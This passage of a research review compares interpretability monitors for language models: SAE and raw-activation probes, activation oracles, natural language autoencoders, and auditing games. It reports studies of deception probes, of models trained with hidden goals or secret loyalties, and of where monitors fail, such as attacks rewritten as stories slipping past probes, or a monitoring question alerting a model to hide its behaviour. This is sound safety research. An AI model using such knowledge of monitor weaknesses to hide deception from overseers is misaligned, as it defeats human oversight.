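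The question prompts the model to gather evidence from the whole text at the position the probe reads. With many labels, max-pooled SAE probes did about as well. Combining the two methods did not substantially improve results, which suggests they extract much the same information.

Prompted probing isn't a post-hoc transformation, because it changes the model's input. The new activation A′ depends on the text and the question, and can't be computed from the original activation A alone. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't require I(Y; A′) ≤ I(Y; A). It still limits A′ to the information about the label in the text, plus whatever the fixed question and the model's weights allow the probe to use.

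The method needs extra computation, but less if the question comes after the text. Suppose a company checks a 2,000-token conversation for ten kinds of harm, with a 40-token question for each. If each question comes before the conversation, the model has to process the conversation ten times, for a total of more than 20,000 tokens. If the questions come after it, the model can process the conversation once and reuse that work, for a total of about 2,400 tokens. The probes were almost as accurate with the question at the end.

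The researchers also warn that the monitoring question could alert a model that was trying to hide its behaviour, and lead it to cover up. A probe on the original activations does not alert the model.

### Personal data in real messages

Unlike the others, Goodfire's detector for Rakuten labels each token as a personal name, address, phone number, email address or none of these. Its probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the one answering users. The team trained the probes on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones.

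The SAE probe found more of the personal data in real messages than any raw-activation probe, and its performance dropped less between synthetic and real data. Pooling can't explain this, because each decision is about a single token. Attention probes, which can also use other tokens, beat the simpler raw-activation probe but not the SAE probe, even after the team tried many settings.

One reason for caution is that Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits commercially from a positive result. Another is that the two main probes used different classifiers, a random forest for the SAE probe and XGBoost for the raw-activation probe, because each worked best with its input. The team also tested a random forest on raw activations for a closer comparison.

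Both classifiers consist of decision trees, which split the data on one input at a time. This suits latents better than raw coordinates, which are rarely meaningful individually. In Bricken and colleagues' biology test, decision trees did better on latents than on raw activations, but worse than logistic regression. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, but XGBoost outperformed it on raw activations. If the team judged this on synthetic messages, the order could be different on real ones.

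A more conventional method, fine-tuning a language model for the same task, also did at least as well as the SAE probe. The fine-tuned model, DeBERTa, is considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and did better when finding at least half of the tokens was enough.

Goodfire argues that probes are still more flexible than fine-tuning, because a company can add new detectors to the same small model at almost no cost. That is a good argument, but it applies to raw-activation probes as well. The SAE probe also beat asking Llama directly whether a message contained personal data, with an F1 of 96% against 51%.

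### Deception

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained linear probes to detect when a model is deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo also tried SAE probes and found that linear probes did better. Goodfire cites the same work as evidence that SAE probes generalise worse out of distribution.

A later comparison found little difference. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, report that SAE latents from Gemma-2-27B performed about as well as raw activations. The kind of lie in the training data mattered more. In a separate test on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, they trained a logistic probe on one mixture of honest and deceptive answers and tested it on four other kinds of lie. The last column shows a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie:

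| The lie | AUC after training on other data | AUC after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the user about what the model is | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing, and means that the probe usually gave honest answers a higher deception score than lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.87, but nobody would know to do this without labels for that kind of lie. The probes in the last column also had an advantage, because they read activations from after a follow-up question about whether the reply had been deceptive. Even so, the gap suggests that the probe failed mainly because it learned the wrong rule from its training data, which can also happen to an SAE probe trained on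 the same data.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points to the same problem. It tested eight earlier linear probes, including Apollo's, on answers that contradict known facts, given by models playing personas. Some developers had presented their probes as deception detectors, although the training data taught the probes to detect false statements. A model playing a character who believes something false makes false statements without trying to deceive anyone.

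Deception research also shows that a raw-activation probe can improve by reading more layers and tokens. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe that read six layers and every token of the last exchange had a median AUC of 0.94 at detecting lies that models told about their hidden goals. The paper's linear probes on a single layer and token reached between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers. This difference is larger than the SAE probe's 0.06 advantage on translated biology requests. An SAE probe that beats a one-layer, one-token baseline may therefore still do worse than a raw-activation probe that reads more layers and tokens.

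A probe with a high AUC can still miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification by AI agents and found an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% at a threshold that flagged 1%. The Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic comparisons of SAE and raw-activation probes report AUC, so they don't show which kind is better at such low false-alarm rates.

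### Which explanations have researchers tested?

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single difference accounts for their results:

| Study | Labels | Tokens read | Shift | Better after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Whole request | All or one, for both probes | New jailbreaks and sources | Raw |
| Tillman and Mossing | Whole text | All for SAE, last for raw | New languages, different conversation format | Raw in two of four cases |
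| Goodfire | Each token | Current token, or all with attention | Synthetic to real messages | SAE |
| Bricken and colleagues | Whole request | All or last, for both probes | Translated and encoded requests | SAE |

Pooling is the best-tested explanation. In OpenAI's study, max-pooling improved results with latents but worsened them with raw coordinates. In Google DeepMind's test, max-pooling gave only a small advantage over reading one token near the end of the request. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model had already gathered the evidence of harmful intent at that token. An SAE probe may therefore have the largest advantage when the evidence is scattered through a text and the raw-activation probe reads only one token.

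Results across languages are contradictory. SAE probes did better than raw-activation probes on translated biology requests, but worse when OpenAI's researchers trained the probes on English and tested them on other languages. Goodfire found that SAE probes did better on Japanese and mixed synthetic data, but not on English alone. However, its probes were trained on data that included Japanese, and the Japanese-only result used a different SAE and version of Llama. One possible explanation is that SAE probes transfer well only if the SAE's training data covered the new language and topic. None of these studies varied that coverage while keeping everything else fixed.

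Researchers have also tried to improve the SAE's training. An SAE can merge concepts that often occur together. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may respond only to short ones, because other latents respond to the rest instead. To address this, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the language model and trained the SAE on the resulting activations. The replacements break up familiar combinations.

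The SAE probes' mean AUC on the eight altered tasks from the 113-dataset study rose by 1.5 points for Pythia-160M and 2.4 points for Gemma-2-2B, but raw-activation probes remained ahead for both models. Poor SAE training therefore explains part of the out-of-distribution gap. The chat-data experiment by Smith and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

Goodfire's explanations for its success are mostly untested. It suggests that the shift to real messages was larger than in earlier studies, that labelling single tokens suits SAEs, and that a smaller SAE generalises better. Its SAE had eight latents per coordinate, while most earlier ones had about 32. But the number of latents hardly mattered in the 113-dataset study's preliminary tests, which is some evidence against the explanation based on size. A direct test would train SAEs of several sizes for the personal-data task and compare them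 using the same classifier.

### What developers deploy

Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini led to monitors in its user-facing products. Kramár and colleagues concentrated on a problem that affects all probes: finding a short attack in a very long prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score 8 and the other million tokens each score −2. The average score is about −2, almost the same as without the attack. Taking the highest score would catch the attack, but there is a good chance that one of a million harmless tokens will score high by accident.

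Their selected probe is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average of the scores inside each window, and uses the highest average. A single odd token rarely raises a whole window, while a harmful sentence does. The team trained all the probes below on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens:

| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed |
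|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax probe, highest scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

The MultiMax probe in the third row passes each activation through a small neural network, finds the best-matching token for each of several learned directions, and adds up the scores. Apart from the neural network, it has the same form as a probe on max-pooled SAE pre-activations, but it learns its directions from labelled examples instead of unlabelled text.

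The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the length problem, but cost 22 times as much.

Anthropic likewise built its monitor on raw activations. Cunningham and colleagues describe a linear probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at once and screens every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. In earlier tests on Claude Sonnet 4, probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

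Both papers mention SAE classifiers only as related work, so the companies' choices don't show that an SAE probe would have been less accurate. The amount of computation may have influenced those choices. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe on one layer needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while running an SAE encoder with 32,768 latents, the size of Goodfire's, takes about 134 million. That is still less than 2% of the computation that Llama 3.1 8B needs. A probe that uses 1,000 ReLU or JumpReLU latents has to compute only those latents, which takes about 4 million multiplications.

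Training and maintaining the SAE is the larger burden. A developer would have to train a new SAE, or at least train the existing one further, for each new model. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer, so an SAE version would need either one SAE per layer or one large SAE for all of them.

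## What changes when a method also uses the model's weights or a second language model?

The data processing inequality limits only what can be computed from a given activation. With access to the model's weights, a researcher can find out how the model would respond if that activation changed, which observed activations alone may not show. A second language model, trained to describe activations in words, can't add information about a request that the request's activation lacks. It can answer questions for which nobody has labelled data, but some of its answers are guesses. In several tests, a model that saw only the input text did as well.

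### What each method takes in

Some of a method's inputs change with each request, such as the activation. Others are the same for every request, such as the weights of a probe, an SAE or the monitored model. These fixed inputs are part of the function applied to the activation, so the inequality still applies when a method uses them.

| Method | New input besides the activation | Fixed knowledge |
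|---|---|---|
| Raw-activation probe | None | Labelled examples |
| SAE probe | None | Labelled examples, unlabelled activations |
| Gradient of the model's output | Other tokens' activations, if the probe reads only one | The model's later weights |
| Language model that describes activations | None | That model's own weights |
| Prompted probing | A new run of the model, with a question added | Labelled examples, the model's weights |

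Only the items in the middle column can add information about the label of a particular request. Fixed knowledge can make that information easier to use, as unlabelled data may do for an SAE. A method can also use fixed knowledge to answer questions about the monitored model itself, which have the same answers for every request.

### Structure that the model does not use

Some interpretability researchers argue that methods restricted to activations tend to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Suppose a model represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. An SAE could have latents for red, blue, square and circle, with two active for each object, or one latent for each kind of object, with only one active. A sparsity penalty favours the second version, but the model's later layers may use colour and shape separately. The activations are the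 same either way, so they aren't enough to determine which description matches the model's computation.

Activations can also reflect patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. If every input is a pair of numbers on a complicated curve, the activations will trace a curve too. An SAE may use hundreds of latents to represent segments of that curve, even if the model treats the two numbers as unrelated.

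This is a smaller problem for a monitor than for someone studying how the model works. A probe for red objects can add the "red square" and "red circle" latents, whether or not the model has a separate feature for red. The problem becomes serious when someone infers from a latent's ability to predict a model's behaviour that the model uses that latent. Researchers have proposed using more of the model to find its features, such as several layers at once, gradients or the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), for example, decomposes the weights.

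### Observing activations and changing them

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are equal on every natural prompt, so that the observed activations are points such as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The model's output is always twice their common value. The later layers might compute this output from either coordinate, or from both:

F(a₁, a₂) = 2a₁ + c(a₂ − a₁)

Suppose the model's output is 2a₁ + c(a₂ − a₁). Every value of c fits the observations, because a₂ − a₁ is always zero in them. Setting the second coordinate of the activation (1, 1) to zero changes the output from 2 to 2 − c. If c is 0, the output depends only on the first coordinate and stays at 2. If c is 2, it depends only on the second and falls to 0. If c is −3, it rises to 5. Collecting more natural prompts would not determine c, and a linear probe on the second coordinate would predict a fall of 2 in all three cases.

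The gradient shows how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Here the gradient is (2 − c, c), so a single backward pass through the model reveals c.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that if a planned change to the activations has any component along a direction in which the observed activations never vary, those observations are compatible with an effect of any size and sign. This assumes that nothing else is known that would restrict how the model responds.

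They then compared gradients with probes on four combinations of model and SAE. When switching off a single latent changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that were active only earlier, which probably explains much of why its rate was below 50%.

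In an example that Guo and colleagues chose after the fact, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

The experiments were an extreme case for the theorem because each group had at most eleven prompts. The activations in a group could therefore vary in at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical change lay outside those directions. More varied prompts would cover more directions, but a probe on one coordinate could still mislead because coordinates that usually rise and fall together are hard to separate.

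The gradient gives a monitor knowledge of how the model works, but no information about a request beyond what the activations of all its tokens already contain.

### Turning activations into text

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They trained a language model on conversations whose properties they knew, for example because an instruction had told the assistant to act like a pirate. The trained model receives the activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

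Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this method to about a million training examples. They added yes-or-no classification tasks and the task of predicting nearby words from activations alone. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it interprets. To insert an activation v, they reserve a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt and change that token's own activation h after the second layer:

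h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The oracle then answers the question as it would answer any other prompt.

Anthropic's method needs no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the monitored model together:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation x and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
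2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate x̂ of the activation.
3. Training reduces the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², as in an SAE. The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction.

Training only to reduce the reconstruction error does not favour readable text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that starting point. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% at the end of training. Translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the descriptions were not a private code between the two models.

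The descriptions can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to find training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

A good reconstruction does not prove that the description is right about what an activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that replacing a true account of the activation's purpose with a false one changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector. An intervention is a stronger test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description in which Claude was planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added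 the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

### What a fixed interpreter can add

An interpreter computes its text Z from the activation, a fixed question and some random sampling, so the inequality I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; A) still holds. In practice, the interpreter loses some information. The formula for inserting activations into an oracle keeps only the activation's direction, so two activations that differ only in length produce the same answers. An oracle may also fail to report a concept that the activation contains, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found for some fine-tuned oracles.

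The interpreter has an advantage because it has already learned what many activations mean. An oracle in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was right 92.5% of the time about a text's language, 85.3% about news topics and 84.1% about singular and plural. None of these tasks was in its training data, and guessing would give 50%. A probe would have needed labelled examples for each task.

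Accuracy alone can't show that an interpreter is reading the activation. If nine requests in ten are harmless, an interpreter that always answers "harmless" is right 90% of the time, but its answers carry no information about the label. Low accuracy can also hide information in an interpreter's outputs. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model defers to the user's opinion, one such oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83 when the researchers ranked examples by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No".

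### Would the input text have been enough?

An interpreter may recover part of the input text from the activation and answer from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared a LatentQA-style interpreter with the same language model shown only the text:

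| Model | Interpreter with activations | Same model with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.68 |

A model was also trained to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at one layer. Llama's average accuracy was 0.64 when it answered from the reconstructed text, compared with 0.61 for the interpreter reading activations from that layer. These questions can't show whether an interpreter reads anything beyond the input text.

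A stricter test compares activations from the same text when the model has been given different information. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They then gave the oracle activations from neutral phrases that occurred in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing fact. Without a probe trained on the same tokens, we can't tell whether the oracle missed the information or the activations lacked it.

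The same oracles did extract information from the activations in other tests. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the model's activations, the output text hardly changed. A model reading that text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. The oracle also predicted earlier words with an F1 of 45%, compared with 19.5% for a model given only the tokens at that point.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a clearer gain. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. On almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen was more accurate when it read the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the information. The descriptions let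 Qwen use more information without increasing the total available. Part of the gain may have come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the summaries that started the autoencoder's training.

The advantage disappeared in a test with stronger readers. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), three leading language models predicted whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Given only the transcript, they achieved AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82 on 1,294 claims. Adding an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder did not improve any model's predictions, and Gemini did significantly worse with two of the three tools.

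### Whose knowledge is it?

An interpreter is a language model, so it may answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues controlled for this by teaching a model facts about fictional people, including invented foods and countries. An interpreter that had not learned these facts scored zero on every question about them.

The researchers then taught the interpreter similar facts. Its average accuracy was 0.24 when the monitored model had also learned them and 0.27 when it had not. In the second case, the facts could only have come from the interpreter. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would often succeed, and the comparison matters more than the exact numbers.

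The activation oracles provide better evidence that a second model can read information from activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original models only, then applied them to copies that had learned a secret word. The word appeared nowhere in the input, so the oracle could learn it only from the activations. It named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. However, guessing the same word often can inflate such scores. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences*, "book" appeared in 40% of one model's descriptions when the secret was another word.

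Anthropic's audit of a deliberately misaligned model does not distinguish in this way between information read from the activations and information recalled from the weights. The model had learned from invented documents about flaws in AI training, and an AI agent had to find this root cause. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary, reports that when agents could not search the training data, those with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12–15% of runs and those without one in under 3%. But the autoencoder began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the documents. An auditor can use that knowledge whatever its source, but a monitor can't treat it as evidence about the current request.

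A simple control is to question the oracle without giving it the activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with questions about topics that Chinese models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle revealed censored facts more readily without the activations than with them. The conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, concludes that the oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers.

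### Can a reader tell true claims from false ones?

A description can identify the right activation and still contain false details. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder's reconstructor to compare descriptions with the real activation. The correct description came closer than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than a copy with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 cases, which is 1.5 standard errors above chance and so could be luck. A human reader would have a harder task because they wouldn't have the real activation to compare against.

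The training objective explains this result, because it rewards descriptions that can be used to reconstruct one activation but never rewards them for ruling out a similar but false description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the objective so that a description must predict the whole range of activations compatible with it, instead of a single vector. This slowed the growth of false claims during training.

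Readers can also filter the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more often true. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Of the kept answers, 94.3% were correct, up from 46.6% without the filter, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) reports that when an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, scoring each one directly is the best way to separate right answers from wrong ones.

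### Comparison with linear probes

Where labels exist, interpreters have not shown an advantage over linear probes. On the fictional people, a logistic probe averaged 0.25 accuracy and the LatentQA-style interpreter averaged 0.24. In Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy test, a probe had an AUC of 0.77 and the oracle 0.60. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers scored the probe on its own training data, and there were only 20 prompts. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle further on specific labelled tasks, but it consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

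Interpreters also take far more compute to run than probes. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A company could instead use an interpreter on a few suspicious conversations to work out what to look for, then collect labels and train a probe to screen the rest.

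## What does a human-readable transformation give that a more accurate classifier does not?

A classifier's score estimates how likely a request is to be harmful. A list of named latents can also show what the classifier relies on and what is wrong with its training data. Researchers have found faults in datasets this way, but in most published cases a simpler method later did about as well. In tests with AI auditors, SAEs have helped only occasionally. The names can also be wrong, so people have to check any conclusions they draw from the latents.

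### A person as a limited predictor

The definition of usable information also applies to people, if the permitted predictors are the judgements that someone could make in the time available. Nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and tell whether a request is harmful, so a raw activation holds almost no usable information for a person. Suppose half of the requests are harmful, and someone who sees the names of the ten most active latents judges 85% of requests correctly. The names give them about 0.39 bits of usable information per request, even if the encoder discarded much of what the activation held.

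A person can also read a probe's score, and if the probe is right 95% of the time, the score gives them about 0.71 bits with less effort than reading a transformation's output. Readability is therefore no advantage when a good probe already answers the question, but it helps with questions that nobody has trained a classifier to answer, such as why the probe flags a request or whether it will still work on next month's traffic.

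High accuracy doesn't settle those questions. If every harmless example in a dataset contained a question mark and no harmful one did, a probe that detected question marks would be perfect on the training data and on held-out examples from the same sources. A probe that detected harm would get the same score. Someone who sees the most predictive latent labeled "question marks" has a good reason to look at the data again.

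### Faults in datasets

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar experience with their training data for harmful intent. They noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmless from harmful requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless requests included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions.

Smith and colleagues write in the summary of their post that they could plausibly have found the problem without an SAE, given more time, but they later write that it isn't clear they would ever have noticed it using only linear probes, unless they had read the data by hand. They add that the SAE doesn't have to belong to the monitored model, because the fault is in the data. A developer could look for such faults with a small open model that already has SAEs.

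Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two of their 113 datasets. One of these, CoLA, is a standard collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent from an SAE with a million latents was active mainly on ungrammatical text and predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.76. It was also active on some sentences labeled grammatical, many of which were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted CoLA's label for 25% of them.

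The true share of wrong labels may well be lower. When native speakers checked CoLA, they disagreed with 13% of its labels. Most of the language models also classified "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as unacceptable, although it is correct, if unusual, English.

The single latent matched the majority verdicts about as often as a 128-latent SAE probe or a logistic probe on raw activations did. Of the three, the latent was the most accurate on the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, and the raw-activation probe was the least accurate. But because there are only two possible answers, a classifier is right about a mislabelled sentence whenever it disagrees with the label, and a coin toss would do that half the time. Since the overall accuracies were about equal, the latent must have made more mistakes than the raw-activation probe on the correctly labelled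 sentences. It was still useful for finding sentences to check.

In the other dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then checked the last token of each text and found that AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. A probe could therefore do well on this dataset without detecting anything about the writing except how it ends.

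Kantamneni and colleagues later reached both conclusions with ordinary logistic probes. For CoLA, they read the sentences labeled grammatical that the probe most confidently judged ungrammatical. For the AI texts, they ran the probe on more than 2.5 million tokens of general text and found that punctuation scored highest.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels reply that the SAE tools still made this work considerably easier. Neuronpedia, a public website, already provides descriptions and example texts for many latents. They also expect the probe method to miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most important feature. For example, suppose a probe's score is 3 times the strength of a "violence" feature plus the strength of a "full stop" feature. The highest-scoring tokens in a large collection will nearly all concern violence, so a reader may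 never notice the full stops. A ranked list of latents could show both. Kantamneni and Engels suggest SAEs might do better in a test that gives people a lot of interpretability work and little time.

### Deleting latents by their descriptions

A person who sees that a probe relies on an irrelevant latent can remove that latent from the probe. In the pruning experiment on altered texts, OpenAI's o1 did this to probes with eight latents, which led to small gains on two of the three tasks.

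The remaining task was to tell whether a historical figure was a politician. Kantamneni and colleagues write in the main text that pruning increased the AUC on this task by 0.077. They almost certainly meant "decreased", because they then conclude that the task needs all eight latents, and in the appendix they list it as the one where pruning failed.

The descriptions were also a weak guide to which latents would work on new data. In the living-room task, the four latents that o1 ranked highest averaged an AUC of 0.59 on the French texts, and the other four averaged 0.52. A latent described as responding to "mentions of rooms or enclosed spaces" scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

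### Removing a known shortcut without labels for it

Deleting latents can help more when the shortcut is strong and a person knows what it is. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and his co-authors trained a classifier on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so the labels didn't show whether it should use profession or gender.

Let g be +1 for women and −1 for men, and let q be +1 for nurses and −1 for professors. If every training example is a female nurse or a male professor, the scores q, g and 2g + q all have the right sign on every example. A classifier that uses 2g + q gives a female professor a score of 1, because g is 1 and q is −1, and so calls her a nurse. Setting g to zero changes her score to −1, which correctly classifies her as a professor. The training labels give no reason to delete g instead of q, but a person can supply one if they can tell which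 latent stands for gender.

The researchers' method, SHIFT, works in three steps:

1. Find the latents inside the language model that affect the classifier's output. Here there were 67.
2. Examine each latent and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in women's biographies.
3. Switch off the irrelevant latents while the language model runs.

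This worked as well as switching off the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender. The researchers found those latents using balanced data with gender labels, which SHIFT doesn't need. SHIFT changes the model's computation, so it isn't a post-hoc transformation, but a person could judge the latents of an SAE probe in the same way. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster method that needs fewer latents than SHIFT, so a person would have less to read.

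Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task easier than he had expected, and he is less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. But he stands by the argument for cases where deleting words wouldn't work. For example, a model's answers might reflect its own beliefs or its estimate of the user's beliefs. If the two always agree in the training data, labels can't separate them, and no particular words mark the difference.

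A commenter doubted that this problem would arise in practice, because developers could put the same effort into creating data that separates the two. SHIFT's advantage in such cases has been argued for but not yet measured.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

SHIFT starts from a shortcut that someone already suspects. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts, meaning ones the researcher could not have named as the answer in advance. They note that the main negative results come from tasks where the concept is given, such as detecting whether a text mentions basketball, while the positive results come from tasks where the concept must be found, such as learning what makes a headline popular. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it predicts clicks.

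Their main evidence is a method some of them developed for headlines. It converts each headline into a vector, trains an SAE on the vectors and selects the latents that best predict how many readers engaged. A language model then describes each selected latent, and the description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model directly. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

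A latent can be useful for discovery even if it makes too many errors for monitoring. Once researchers get the idea of protests from a latent, they can mark which headlines concern protests and test the idea without the latent. They could still have found the right hypothesis if the latent was inactive on half of those headlines, but a monitor built on it would miss that half.

Researchers need to test the hypotheses on headlines they did not use to select the latents, because a search through thousands of latents will find some that fit by chance. Out of 16,384 latents with no connection to popularity, about 820 would look significant at the usual 5% level.

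Some evidence doesn't fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts. Goodfire's system detects known kinds of personal data, but its SAE probe beat the raw-activation probes. Debugging a dataset is a kind of discovery, but ordinary probes found the same faults as SAEs. Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs being useful for known concepts, and they acknowledge that some researchers consider tasks involving known concepts more important. Marks, for example, attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated.

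People may also not need SAEs to come up with hypotheses. *Would this change your answer?* tested this on four published cases in which a text-producing interpreter had pointed to the cause of a model's odd behaviour, such as replying in Russian to an English message. The researchers gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

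The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, though, and may have made the causes easier to guess. The test also starts from a behaviour someone has already noticed, whereas an interpreter or an SAE may be more useful for searching many transcripts for something odd. The researchers accept that this is a real use.

### Do auditors do better with these tools?

An auditing game measures discovery more directly. Researchers train a flaw into a model, and auditors who haven't been told what it is try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, the flaw was a hidden goal of exploiting errors in how training rewarded the model. Three of four human teams found it.

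The study used SAEs, among other methods, and found that semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning, was a good alternative to them, although SAEs had at first seemed to have a clear advantage. Marks later wrote that training data was easier to understand without interpretability tools than he had realised. Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool contributes, and people can't repeat the same game once they know the answer.

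AI auditors can repeat an investigation many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to confess to them. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

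With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations at all. It generated many varied openings for texts and had the model continue them. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, although they did help in one case, a model that was secretly biased against AI regulation:

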